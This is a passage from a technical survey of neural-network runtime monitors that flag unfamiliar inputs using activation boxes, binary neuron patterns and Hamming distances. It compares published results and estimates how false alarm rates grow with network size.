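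The boxes for traffic signs were too tight because each class had fewer than 1,000 training images. Henzinger and colleagues therefore used coarser clusters (τ = 0.3 instead of 0.07) and enlarged every box by 10%.

### Memory and running time

The binary monitor worked on the smaller network's 40-neuron layer. Henzinger and colleagues could not finish building it for the larger network, whose last hidden layer has 84 neurons, because it ran out of memory on a computer with 8 GB. The 2018 paper had put the practical limit at around 200 neurons, but its traffic-sign monitor covered only a quarter of those 84 neurons. The two-bit code might reach the same limit with far fewer neurons, since it turns 40 neurons into 80 bits.

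On the digits, the box monitor checked 10,000 images in 2 seconds, compared with 17 seconds for the binary monitor, even though the boxes covered four layers and the binary patterns only one. The reported building times were 8 seconds for the box monitor and 48 seconds for the binary monitor, but the 8 seconds appear to leave out clustering. The paper's run-time table lists 7.6 seconds for creating the boxes and another 158.8 seconds for clustering, which together are more than three times the binary monitor's building time. Engineers build the monitor only once, before deployment. In operation, checking an image took less than a millisecond on all four datasets.

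### Several layers and other shapes

To monitor several layers, Henzinger and colleagues give each layer its own boxes and accept an input only if it passes at every layer. They don't join the layers into one long vector because clustering works poorly in very high dimensions. They tried every combination of the last three hidden layers of the digit network. Adding layers produced more alarms, and most of the additional ones were correct. The last layer alone did about as well as any combination when the network was trained on many of the digits, but when it was trained on only a few, monitoring several layers together worked better than monitoring any single one.

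They also tried replacing the boxes with other shapes. Balls were too coarse. A ball has the same radius in every direction, so it fits badly when some neurons vary much more than others. An octagon is a box with its corners cut off. It records the range of each neuron, plus the range of the sum and difference of every pair of neurons. In the five-vector example, the sums run from 0.6 to 1.3, so an octagon rejects (0.9, 0.9), whose sum is 1.8. It still accepts (0.5, 0.6), which lies in the gap between the clusters and outside both of the small boxes.

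Octagons take a lot of computation because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of neurons. For 40 neurons, an octagon needs 3,200 limits and a box needs 80. On the digits, boxes in four layers detected more than octagons in one layer, raised fewer false alarms, and took 2 seconds instead of 121. This shows that a team with limited computing time gets more from simple checks in several layers than from an elaborate one in a single layer. It doesn't show that a box is the better shape for a given layer, because the boxes covered three more layers than the octagons.

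### Measuring how far outside an input falls

A vector just outside a box triggers the same alarm as one far away. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no answer with a score. One version counts the ranges the input falls outside, and another adds up how far outside them it falls. Both take the lowest score among the predicted class's boxes. Because the network may be uncertain between classes, the paper also tests averaging the scores of all classes, weighted by the network's softmax probabilities.

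They return to on-off patterns to form the clusters. In a fully connected ReLU network, they group training inputs whose patterns are a small Hamming distance apart, then draw boxes around the actual neuron values. Within one linear region of the network, each neuron's value before ReLU is an affine function of the input, so a box is a set of linear inequalities, and the inputs it accepts there form a single convex piece. Grouping similar patterns limits the number of neurons whose ranges include zero, which matters because a box with n such neurons can accept up to 2^n separate pieces in different regions.

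Image networks need a different record, because a convolutional filter produces a value at every position in the image and the values move when the object moves. For each filter, Yahiaoui and colleagues record the lowest value, the highest value and the fraction of positions where the filter is on. They then rescale the vectors of lowest and highest values to a fixed norm, so only the proportions between filters remain. Doubling every value in such a layer would not change the score. The rescaling therefore loses some of the information about activation strength that boxes were meant to preserve, though Yahiaoui and colleagues report that it tends to improve detection.

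They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random out-of-distribution input a higher score than a random familiar one, where 0.5 is chance. The "far" test sets look very different from the training images, while the "near" ones contain new classes in similar-looking photographs. These are the results for the version that counts violations, next to plain softmax confidence:

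| Training images | Test set | Softmax confidence | Boxes alone | Boxes weighted by class probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | far | 0.907 | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 0.778 | 0.880 | 0.887 |
| ImageNet-200 | far | 0.901 | 0.915 | 0.948 |
| ImageNet-1K | far | 0.852 | 0.918 | 0.951 |
| CIFAR-10 | near | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.907 |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 0.803 | 0.775 | 0.800 |
| ImageNet-200 | near | 0.833 | 0.799 | 0.836 |
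| ImageNet-1K | near | 0.760 | 0.755 | 0.786 |

Boxes are clearly better at spotting images that look very different. On the near sets, boxes alone do worse than softmax confidence in three cases out of four, and the weighted version catches up partly because it also uses the softmax probabilities. These results are less favorable to boxes than those from 2019, when Henzinger and colleagues compared their boxes with softmax confidence at only two fixed thresholds. AUROC takes all thresholds into account.

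More boxes per class improved detection on CIFAR-10 but slightly reduced it on the near sets for CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 has fewer training images per class, and the lowest and highest values in a small cluster depend heavily on a few images. K-means did worse than a method that merges clusters based on the distance between their two farthest points, which tends to produce compact groups that fit a box well.

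### Object detectors and a language model

Box monitors can also monitor models other than classifiers. Dario and colleagues used value ranges to monitor their runway detector, and BAM, a 2024 design for robots and vehicles, uses boxes to monitor object detectors in real time. Some of BAM's designers later adapted the idea to language models in *LoRA-BAM* (Wu, Duan and colleagues, 2025).

They fine-tuned a small language model, with half a billion parameters, to answer medical exam questions. They used LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, and built boxes from the values inside those matrices. They widened each range by a multiple Δ of its standard deviation within the cluster. The monitor should flag questions on other subjects but accept reworded medical questions, so they also added a penalty to the fine-tuning that pulls the vectors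 of a question and its paraphrase closer together.

For comparison, they used Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a vector is from the average of the training vectors and allows for their spread in each direction. The table gives the share of questions that each monitor rejected. The boxes in the first column use Δ = 1, and the other three monitors have thresholds meant to accept 95% of familiar questions:

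| Questions | Boxes, ordinary fine-tuning | Mahalanobis, ordinary fine-tuning | Boxes, with paraphrase penalty | Mahalanobis, with paraphrase penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, reworded | 9% | 6% | 3% | 7% |
| Anatomy | 22% | 24% | 55% | 25% |
| Biology | 34% | 52% | 58% | 49% |
| Nutrition | 39% | 35% | 91% | 35% |
| Law | 55% | 81% | 95% | 96% |
| Computer science | 54% | 97% | 84% | 77% |

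With the penalty, boxes reject far more anatomy and nutrition questions than Mahalanobis distance does, and fewer reworded medical ones. Without the penalty, they raise more false alarms and catch fewer questions in four of the five other subjects. The advantage therefore depends on the altered training, so a team has to control the fine-tuning to get it, rather than just attach the monitor to a finished model. The evidence is also limited, with 100 questions per outside subject and few random seeds, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. It is also debatable whether a model trained for medical exams should refuse a question about anatomy.

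## Choosing layers and neurons in large networks and transformers

The digit network in the 2018 experiments has 40 neurons in its last hidden layer, and its monitor reads all of them. VGG-16, a widely used image classifier from 2014, has 4,096 neurons in each of its last two hidden layers. Its early layers apply 64 filters at every position of a 224 × 224 image, which gives about 3.2 million values per layer.

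A decision diagram can't hold patterns of that length. Cheng and colleagues put the practical limit at about 200 bits, which would cover less than 5% of a single 4,096-neuron layer. Boxes and plain arrays have no such limit, but it can still help to leave neurons out, because each extra neuron is one more place where a familiar input can differ from the record, and many neurons have little to do with the network's answer. So a team with a large network has to choose which layers to read, then which neurons within them.

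### Late layers and early layers

Most designs monitor layers near the output. Henzinger and colleagues state that this choice assumes activations there are similar for inputs of the same class and different for inputs of different classes. If that holds, the recorded activations for each class fill a small region, leaving plenty of space outside it where unfamiliar inputs can fall. Early layers tend to respond to edges, colours and textures, which vary a lot among pictures of the same thing.

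Training a network to name objects encourages it to discard everything else about the image in successive layers. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared ordinary photographs with corrupted ones in a network trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. When they plotted features from successive layers, the corrupted photographs were most clearly separated from the ordinary ones in layers 4 and 7 and largely overlapped with them in the final layer.

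The best layer for the detector depended on what was unusual about the images. Earlier layers worked better for corrupted photographs and close-ups of textures. The final layer worked best for NINCO, a set of images of objects outside the 1,000 classes, and for ImageNet-R, which has drawings and sculptures of objects from those classes. Using intermediate layers along with the final one improved detection on every test set.

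Whether it matters that a monitor on the last hidden layer misses corrupted images depends on what the alarm is for. Two images with the same values in that layer get the same output. If the network has filtered out the noise from a picture of a cat, its answer is as good as it would be for a clean picture, and no alarm is needed. But noise can also shift the cat's activations into the range typical of dogs, so the layer's values look normal even though the answer is wrong. A monitor on an early layer could flag both pictures, but it couldn't tell which one the network had misclassified.

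### Selecting neurons by their influence on the answer

When a layer is too wide for a decision diagram, Cheng and colleagues keep only the neurons with the most influence on the class in question. They measure influence by the gradient, the rate at which the score for class c changes as neuron i changes:

|∂n_c / ∂n_i|

Here n_c is the score for the class and n_i is the neuron's value. The score is a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer plus a constant, so for those neurons the gradient is the weight that connects the neuron to the class, and it needs no computation. If the score for "stop sign" is 2n₁ − 3n₂ + 0.1n₃, a monitor limited to two neurons keeps n₁ and n₂. It keeps n₂ even though that neuron counts against the class, because neurons are ranked by the absolute value of the gradient.

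Their stop-sign monitor kept 21 of 84 neurons in this way, so each recorded pattern matched 2^63 (about 9 quintillion) patterns of the full layer.

In earlier layers, the gradient depends on the input. In the three-neuron network from the first section, c = max(0, a + 2b − 1), so the gradient of the output with respect to a is 1 when c is on and 0 when c is off. A single ranking of the neurons in such a layer therefore requires combining the gradients from many inputs, and the 2018 paper doesn't specify how.

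The ranking has weaknesses even in the last layer. A neuron with a weight of 2 whose value never exceeds 0.1 can add at most 0.2 to the score, while one with a weight of 0.5 and values up to 10 can add 5. Because the network picks the class with the highest score, only differences between scores affect its decision. A neuron that adds 3 to the scores of all 43 traffic-sign classes has a large gradient for each class but no effect on the decision. A neuron that is on for every input adds nothing to an on-off pattern, however large its weight. Cheng and colleagues didn't compare their 21 neurons with a random 21 or with all 84, so we don't know how much the selection helped.

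*Neuron Activation Coverage* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) uses a different criterion that combines a neuron's output with its influence on the decision, which deals with the first weakness. Henzinger and colleagues suggest that principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, could identify the relevant neurons for each class, but they leave this to future work.

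The 2023 tutorial by Cheng and colleagues describes a method by Yan, Chen, Gao and Yan that selects neurons whose values before ReLU are always above zero, or always below zero, for a given class. It raises an alarm when too many of these neurons fall outside their usual bounds. This selection excludes neurons that switch on and off among ordinary pictures of the class, which a gradient ranking may well keep. It also makes the record tiny, because neurons that never switch together produce only one pattern.

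### Patterns from convolutional layers

The 2018 paper suggests treating a convolutional layer as a very wide ordinary layer, with one neuron for each filter at each position. For one of the later layers of VGG-16, with 512 filters and a 28 × 28 grid of positions, that means patterns of 401,408 bits. Olber, Radlak and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of out-of-distribution samples using binary neuron activation patterns*, which appeared at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2023, found a way to get this down to 512. It works in three steps:

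1. Take each channel (the grid of values that one filter produces) and pool it into a single number, either the maximum or the average.
2. Turn each number into a bit by comparing it with a percentile of the values, such as the 30th or the 90th.
3. Store the training patterns in a graphics-processor array and compare new ones with them by XOR, as described earlier. Flag an image if its smallest Hamming distance to any stored pattern exceeds the radius.

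The array is small by modern standards. At 512 bits each, the patterns of 60,000 training images take up less than 4 megabytes.

The threshold is a percentile because zero would work poorly after pooling. The maximum of a 28 × 28 channel is positive if even one of its 784 neurons is on, so most bits could be 1 for almost any image. However, the paper describes the percentile in two ways. In the text, it is computed from the values within the image's own pattern, so the 90th percentile would give about 51 of the 512 channels a 1 in every image. In the formula, each channel has its own threshold, based on its values across a dataset, so the number of 1s can vary. Doubling every value in the layer for one image would leave its pattern unchanged under the first definition but could add many 1s under the second.

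Olber and colleagues (2023) also offer a theoretical reason for using bits. Training adjusts a neuron's incoming weights in proportion to a gradient, which is zero for a ReLU neuron that is off. An image therefore doesn't change the incoming weights of the neurons it leaves off. They prove this for fully connected layers in the paper's supplementary material and take it as evidence that the bits are a sufficient record of the training images.

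The proof is correct, but it supports less than is claimed. When a neuron is on, the same gradient depends on the size of the incoming values, so size matters in training too. The proof also applies only to a threshold of zero, while the method uses the 90th percentile in convolutional layers. With that threshold, a channel can be strongly active, and can have learned a great deal from the image, and still get a 0.

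### Tuning the pattern monitor

Olber and colleagues found no layer that worked best everywhere, so they test each layer separately, with different percentiles and both kinds of pooling, on a validation set of out-of-distribution images. They keep an odd number of the best layers and combine them either by voting or by adding up how far each distance lies above or below its radius. Their monitor therefore needs examples of unfamiliar images in addition to the familiar, labelled images that were enough to set the 2018 monitor's radius.

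What the team chooses as examples has a large effect. The supplement shows results for the fifth layer of a VGG-16 trained on pictures of clothing. The figures are accuracies, meaning the share of images that the monitor correctly sorts into familiar and unfamiliar:

| Unfamiliar images | 30th percentile | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 83% | 64% |
| Random noise | 67% | 79% |

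A team that tuned the monitor on noise would choose the 90th percentile and then do badly on digits. Voting among several layers has had mixed results, though it should reduce this problem because each layer has its own settings. With settings chosen by validation accuracy, going from three voting layers to nine raised the average accuracy from 79.6% to 83.3% on VGG-16 but lowered it from 77.8% to 77.5% on ResNet-50, a deeper network.

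### Results on seven image datasets

For each experiment in the main test, Olber and colleagues trained the network on one dataset, tuned the monitor on a second, and tested it with unfamiliar images from a third. This is stricter than tuning and testing on the same kind of unfamiliar image, and closer to real use, where nobody knows in advance which unfamiliar inputs will appear. They ran 308 experiments with VGG-16 and ResNet-50, using MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, NotMNIST (letters) and four sets of colour photographs (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and Tiny ImageNet).

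They compared the patterns with many other detectors. The closest rivals were Mahalanobis distance and ODIN, which slightly alters the image and softens the output probabilities before it judges the network's confidence. The table gives the AUROC for each training dataset, with the better-scoring version of the pattern monitor for each network:

| Training images | VGG-16: patterns | VGG-16: Mahalanobis | VGG-16: ODIN | ResNet-50: patterns | ResNet-50: Mahalanobis | ResNet-50: ODIN |
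|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.925 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.984 | 0.986 | 0.888 | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.834 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.836 | 0.887 | 0.915 | 0.836 | 0.849 | 0.923 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.772 | 0.682 | 0.784 | 0.661 | 0.654 | 0.760 |
| STL-10 | 0.952 | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.805 | 0.758 | 0.889 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.929 | 0.843 | 0.749 | 0.833 | 0.818 | 0.832 |
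| Average | 0.914 | 0.884 | 0.865 | 0.857 | 0.846 | 0.856 |

On VGG-16, the patterns clearly lead on average, mostly because of STL-10 and Tiny ImageNet. The difference is 0.03, and the paper's figure of 3.4% is a relative gain. On ResNet-50, the patterns and ODIN practically tie on average, but ODIN does much better on three of the four sets of colour photographs and much worse on digits and clothing. For photographs on a ResNet, this table gives little reason to switch to patterns.

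The comparison by accuracy is weaker still. Olber and colleagues tried 16 configurations for each network, varying the number of layers, how they were combined and the criteria for choosing settings. They then reused the best configurations' scores in the final comparison, but ran the rival methods with the settings from their official implementations. On VGG-16, Mahalanobis distance reaches 82.3%, and only 2 of the 16 configurations beat it. On ResNet-50, it reaches 78.9%, and 7 of the 16 beat it. So I think the abstract's claim of "high performance" is fair, but the claim to have beaten the state of the art is unproven, at least for accuracy.

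Processing an image with the monitor took 8 milliseconds for VGG-16 and 15 for ResNet-50 on a graphics card that was already several years old. Mahalanobis distance took 217 and 86 milliseconds, and a plain check of the output probabilities took 2 and 7.

Pooling also loses information. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Neural Activation Prior* that, in the last channels before pooling, familiar images are much more likely than unfamiliar ones to make a few neurons respond very strongly. One number per channel can't distinguish a few strong responses from many moderate ones, and a single bit per channel keeps even less information.

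### When is a transformer neuron on?

The methods described so far rely on ReLU, or at least on convolutional filters. Language models and many newer image models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or patches of an image, and carries a list of numbers for each token through its layers. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and then a feed-forward block processes each token separately. The "neurons" of a transformer are normally the units in the middle of the feed-forward block.

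Many transformers use the GELU activation function, which multiplies its input x by the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. It outputs 0.841 for x = 1, −0.159 for x = −1, and −0.004 for x = −3. A ReLU neuron would output exactly zero for both negative inputs, but a GELU neuron's output only approaches zero as x becomes very negative, so the neuron has no definite off state.

Activation patterns are harder to define for SwiGLU, which is common in recent language models, because a unit can have a negative output even when it is strongly active. Each unit computes two numbers from its input, a gate g and a second value u, and outputs g · sigmoid(g) · u, where the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With g = 2 and u = −3, the output is about −5.3. The gate is open and the unit strongly affects the next layer, but a bit that records whether the output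 is positive would be 0, while one that records whether g is positive would be 1.

According to the 2018 paper, its monitor works for networks of any size as long as the monitored neurons are ReLUs. The tutorial replaces the threshold of zero with an adjustable threshold α, so a neuron counts as on when its value exceeds α. This allows patterns to be defined for any transformer, but the choice of α is a convention.

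A recent study of language models shows what a threshold of zero can miss. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) looks for neurons that respond differently to one language than to six others, and describes four cases:

| Values for the target language | Values for the other languages | Does an on-off bit at zero separate them? |
|---|---|---|
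| positive | negative | yes |
| negative | positive | yes, with the bit reversed |
| positive, different size | positive | no |
| negative, different size | negative | no |

LAPE, an older method for finding such neurons, detects only the first case. An on-off monitor would also detect the second but would miss the last two, where a box or a two-bit code could still detect a difference. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) labels a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate features, each with its own description.

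Attention causes a different problem because two inputs with the same complete on-off pattern can go through different calculations, even if all the transformer's feed-forward neurons are ReLUs. In a ReLU network without attention, a complete pattern fixes the affine function that the network computes. A transformer has no linear regions in this sense because attention computes softmax(qkᵀ/√d)v, where q, k and v are vectors that the layer derives from the tokens and d is the length of k. Suppose a token divides its attention between two others. If their scores are equal, each gets 50%. If one score rises by 2, the split changes smoothly to 88% and 12%, and no neuron has to switch on or off.

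### One pattern for every token

At each layer, a transformer produces one activation pattern per token, while an image classifier with ordinary layers produces one per image. The labels in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* run from layer 0 to layer 31 and go as high as neuron 12,829, so a full pattern for that model has over 400,000 bits per token.

A monitor could check every token, which gives a long text many chances to set off an alarm. It could check only the last token, but the activations there may not reflect what was unusual about the text. Or it could pool over the tokens, as Olber and colleagues pool over positions in an image, and count a neuron as active if it is active on any token.

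Pooling makes the pattern depend on the length of the text. If a neuron is active on 1% of tokens, and tokens are independent, it is active at least once in about 10% of texts with 10 tokens and in over 99% of texts with 500. A monitor whose recorded patterns come from short questions might flag a long question because of its length.

Some tokens also need special treatment. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) finds abnormally large values on the first token of a text and on tokens with little meaning, such as full stops. In the feed-forward neurons, these values occur in a few early and late layers, mostly in the same positions. Every text has a first token, so these values could dominate any maximum taken over the tokens, and a box that includes them would be far too wide for the other tokens. It would make sense to leave out the first token or keep a separate record for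 it.

### What researchers have tried on language models

No published study seems to have built the 2018 monitor for a language model, recording on-off neuron patterns from the training text and raising an alarm for any pattern outside that record. The closest work is LoRA-BAM, the box monitor for a medical-exam model, which records only the fine-tuning data. This avoids one of the main difficulties, the size of a large model's original training text, which can run to trillions of tokens. Storing just 4,096 bits for each of a trillion tokens would take about 500 terabytes.

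Neuron coverage, a related idea from software testing, is the share of neurons that a set of test inputs activates at least once. The theory is that a test set that leaves many neurons inactive has tested little of the network. Coverage normally treats each neuron separately, so it doesn't record which neurons are active together, as a pattern monitor does. For example, the patterns 110 and 001 together cover all three neurons, but the pattern 111 would still be new.

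Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested several kinds of coverage on transformer language models, including BERT, GPT-2 and T5. In the basic version, a neuron is on if its highest output reaches a user-set threshold. Other versions look at combinations of neurons within a layer or across layers. The researchers added either adversarial examples that make the model fail or inputs with mere noise to a test set. The adversarial examples raised coverage by only 0.32% more than the noisy inputs did. Ren and colleagues conclude that most of the extra coverage comes from the inputs being new, whether or not the model gets them wrong.

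That result is discouraging for runtime monitors but not decisive, because it concerns whole test sets and a monitor checks single inputs. Coverage was better at measuring variety. It behaved as it should in 26 of 33 configurations in tests of the spread of the inputs, and in 30 of 33 in tests of the range of categories. Using coverage to guide the search for new adversarial examples increased their number slightly, by 4.56% according to the abstract and 3.35% according to the introduction.

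**Sets of active neurons** can also help pick the best of several answers. *Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?* (2025) records which neurons are active while a model answers the same question several times. In a preliminary experiment on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the sets formed clusters, and wrong answers tended to lie at the edges. This method resembles a Hamming-distance check, but it compares each answer with the model's other answers instead of the training record. It therefore needs no access to the training data, but it can't flag a question on which the model makes the same mistake every time.

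*H-Neurons* (2025) selects neurons by measuring how much each one contributes to a response and training a linear classifier to tell hallucinations (confident false statements) from faithful answers. The classifier relies on a very small subset of the neurons, and the paper tests it on six language models. Unlike a gradient ranking, this selection needs labelled examples of hallucinations. The classifier therefore detects one known kind of error, and there is no reason to expect it to react to new inputs in general.

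**Sparse autoencoders** may be a better source of bits than neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites a layer's activations as a longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any one input. The "top-k" type keeps the k largest features and sets the rest to exactly zero, which restores the clear off state that GELU and SwiGLU lack. The features also tend to be easier to interpret than neurons, so the monitor could list the concepts that triggered an alarm.

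Karmacharya and colleagues similarly use top-k features, but for images, and they keep the features' magnitudes instead of reducing them to bits. For each layer, they compare an image's features with the average for the predicted class, then average the results over the layers. On a vision transformer, this method detects new kinds of image with an average AUROC of 0.924, compared with 0.894 for the best of seven older detectors. On ResNet-50, the advantage almost disappears (0.896 against 0.893). The transformer's score also varies by dataset, from 0.986 for handwritten digits to 0.726 for SSB-Hard, whose classes resemble those the network was trained on.

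Nobody appears to have published a comparable test with on-off features in a language model, but existing data give some idea of the patterns. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports how often features come on in one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, with 4,096 features and 64 on at a time (k = 64). The typical feature is on for between 1% and a few percent of tokens. This setup allows roughly 10^142 patterns. A language model surely uses only a minute fraction of them, but the study's sample of 128,000 tokens could contain at most 128,000, so a monitor that required an exact match would probably flag many unseen patterns in ordinary text.

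## How the false alarm rate grows with network size

Each additional neuron a monitor reads gives a familiar input another way to trigger a false alarm by producing a response not recorded in training. How fast the false alarm rate rises depends on what the monitor stores, how much data it recorded from, and whether the neurons vary independently or are correlated.

Most of the answers come from elementary probability. Some of the calculations below are only illustrations, because they use an invented probability or assume that neurons are independent, which real neurons are not.

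### Counting the patterns that occur once

Suppose a monitor accepts only exact matches, and ten familiar inputs of one class produced the pattern 110 five times, 100 three times, and 011 and 001 once each. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next familiar input has an unseen pattern as the share of recorded inputs whose pattern occurs only once. Here that is two in ten, or 20%.

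To see why, set one of the ten inputs aside at random and check it against the other nine. It looks new if no other input shares its pattern, which is true of two of the ten. If all inputs come independently from the same source, nothing distinguishes the one set aside from the next one to arrive. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, give the exact version:

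E[M₀] = f₁(n + 1) / (n + 1)

M₀ is the "missing mass", the total probability of patterns that none of the n recorded inputs produced, and f₁(n + 1) is the expected number of patterns that occur exactly once among n + 1 inputs. A team with only n inputs can estimate M₀ by counting the patterns that occur exactly once among them and dividing by n.

For a monitor without a radius, the missing mass is the false alarm rate, so a team can estimate the rate from the record alone. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case mean squared error of the estimate between 0.608/n and 0.618/n, where n is the number of inputs in the record. With 6,000 inputs, the typical error is at most about one percentage point. The missing mass also varies little from one random training set to another. For a record of 6,000 inputs, it has less than a 0.5% chance of exceeding its average by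 3 percentage points, according to a bound quoted in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

Cheng and colleagues' digit monitor flagged 7.66% of images at radius 0. The Good–Turing estimate would be about the same if 460 of the roughly 6,000 training images of a digit each had a pattern that none of the others had.

The width of the layer affects the false alarm rate only through the number of patterns that familiar inputs produce. A layer of 40 neurons could form a trillion patterns, but those that familiar inputs never produce don't affect the rate. Suppose familiar inputs produce K patterns, all equally likely. With n training inputs, the expected false alarm rate is (1 − 1/K)^n. For n = 6,000, it is 0.2% if K is 1,000, 37% if K is 6,000 and 90% if K is 60,000.

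### Almost every image in its own region

*Neural networks behave as hash encoders* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2021) reports how many different patterns whole training sets produce across all the neurons of a network. If n inputs produce m different patterns, the "redundancy ratio" is (n − m)/n, which is 0 when every input has its own pattern. The ratio was almost 0 for all nine convolutional networks trained on MNIST or CIFAR-10.

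A shared pattern accounts for at least two inputs, so if this ratio is R, at least 1 − 2R of the inputs have a pattern to themselves. With R = 0.01, Good–Turing predicts that an exact-match monitor would flag at least 98% of familiar inputs. On the CIFAR-10 training images, even the narrowest fully connected networks in the study, with five hidden layers, had a ratio of only about 0.1, which still implies a false alarm rate of at least 80%. Ji, Pascanu and colleagues (2021), in *Test Sample Accuracy Scales with Training Sample Density in Neural Networks*, likewise state that test inputs to deep networks overwhelmingly have unseen patterns.

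Width made the biggest difference in small networks. For networks with one hidden layer trained on MNIST, the ratio fell from nearly 1 to almost 0 as the layer widened. The position of the layer matters too. He et al. examined each layer separately in a network with five hidden layers of 40 neurons, using CIFAR-10. Almost every photograph had its own pattern in the first layer, but photographs increasingly shared patterns in later layers. Combining layers made the patterns more distinct again.

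This helps explain how the 2018 digit monitor could work. It reads the last 40 ReLUs of a deep network, where training has grouped images of the same digit together. A monitor that read the same number of neurons in the first layer could easily raise far more false alarms.

The evidence leaves it unclear whether longer training would raise or lower a monitor's false alarm rate. He and colleagues found that the redundancy ratio fell as training went on, so patterns became more distinct. But on MNIST the ratio was almost 0 even before training, because random weights already divide the input space finely. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) describes work by Humayun and others in which the number of regions near the data dropped significantly in the final phase of training. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because counting the regions around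 an image isn't the same as counting how many images share a region.

The training objective may also have an effect. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) compares four ways of training a network on a two-dimensional toy dataset. The ordinary supervised classifier ended up with the most linear regions.

He and colleagues also tried random inputs on their MNIST networks and got a redundancy ratio above 0.8. They take this as a sign that training makes regions smaller near the data than far from it. A simpler possible explanation is that the random inputs were much closer together than the digits, which would make them share patterns anyway. He and colleagues drew these inputs from a ball of radius 1. In 784 dimensions, nearly all of such a ball lies close to its surface, so the inputs had a length of about 1, while a typical MNIST image has a length of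 about 9.

In *Discrete Functional Geometry of ReLU Networks via ReLU Transition Graphs*, Dhayalkar (2025) fed a grid of 100 × 100 points to small networks with two inputs and recorded the activation pattern for each point. The diversity of the patterns, measured by their entropy, increased with network width and then levelled off in very wide networks. The grid's size may partly explain the levelling off, because 10,000 points can produce at most 10,000 patterns, however many the network has.

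The effective size of a pattern can also be smaller than the number of neurons. Earlier work cited by He and colleagues found that a large proportion of the ReLUs in trained networks were either on for every training example or off for every one, so they added no new patterns. *ReLU Networks as Random Functions* (2025) uses this in its calculations by letting only the less predictable neurons vary, because estimating the probability of every pattern in a large network from samples is infeasible.

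### What a limit on the number of regions can show

Typical networks come nowhere near the exponential number of patterns that depth makes possible. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, prove a limit on the average number of regions in a cube of input space, per unit of volume. For a network with N neurons and an input of D numbers, the limit is

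(T·N)^D / D! if N ≥ D, and 2^N if N ≤ D.

T is a constant that does not depend directly on depth. The average is over random weights and biases. The theorem requires that the weights and biases have continuous distributions, that the biases not be too concentrated around particular values, and that the neurons' gradients not be too large. The network also can't reuse weights in several places, which excludes convolutional networks, although Hanin and Rolnick believe a similar result holds for them.

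The theorem doesn't guarantee that these conditions still hold after training, so they tested this experimentally. For a network with three layers of 32 neurons and a two-dimensional input space, a simple version of the formula predicts 96²/2 = 4,608 regions, compared with 2^96 (about 8 × 10^28) conceivable patterns. The measured number of regions started near the prediction and stayed within a small multiple of it, even when they trained the network to memorize random labels.

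This helps monitors only when the input has very few dimensions. If a pattern occurs with probability p, the chance that it is absent from n recorded inputs and then appears in the next one is p(1 − p)^n, which is never more than 1/(en), where e ≈ 2.718. With K patterns, an exact-match monitor's expected false alarm rate is therefore at most K/(en). For a network with 4,608 regions and a record of 60,000 inputs, the expected rate is at most about 2.8%, whatever the distribution of the inputs.

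An MNIST image has 784 dimensions. A network with 96 neurons has fewer neurons than that, so the theorem does not lower the limit below 2^96. For 10,000 neurons and T = 1, the limit is about 10^1,200. That is far below 2^10,000 (about 10^3,010) but still far more than the number of images anyone could record. The resulting limit on the false alarm rate exceeds 100%, so it is uninformative.

The theorem also can't show that a new image will land in a new region. It gives only an upper limit, so the actual number of regions could be anything smaller, even one. Even an exact count wouldn't be enough, because a network could have 10^1,200 regions while 99.9% of familiar images fell in ten of them. The evidence that familiar images do land in new regions comes from counting the patterns of real images, as He and colleagues did.

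### How far the radius has to grow

A radius makes up for some of the one-off patterns. As an illustration, suppose a record contains one pattern, and each bit of a familiar input differs from it independently with probability 0.02. The number of differing bits follows a binomial distribution, which gives these rates:

| Neurons | Average number of differing bits | Flagged at radius 2 | Smallest radius that flags under 5% |
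|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.8 | 5% | 2 |
| 100 | 2 | 32% | 5 |
| 400 | 8 | 99% | 13 |
| 4,096 | 82 | nearly 100% | 97 |

At 400 neurons, a radius of 13 brings the rate back to about 3%. Scaling the radius in proportion to the layer's width, from 2 to 20, would be too loose and flag fewer than one input in ten thousand. The share of differing bits varies less from input to input in a wide layer, so the radius can be a smaller share of the bits, falling from 5% at 40 neurons to 2.4% at 4,096.

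Some evidence supports the assumption that the number of differing bits grows in proportion to the number of neurons. Hanin and Rolnick predict that a straight line through the input space crosses about as many regions as the network has neurons, and their measurements for the 96-neuron network agree. Each crossing normally flips one neuron's bit. If the rule holds at every size, two images a fixed distance apart will differ in roughly ten times as many bits in a network with ten times as many neurons.

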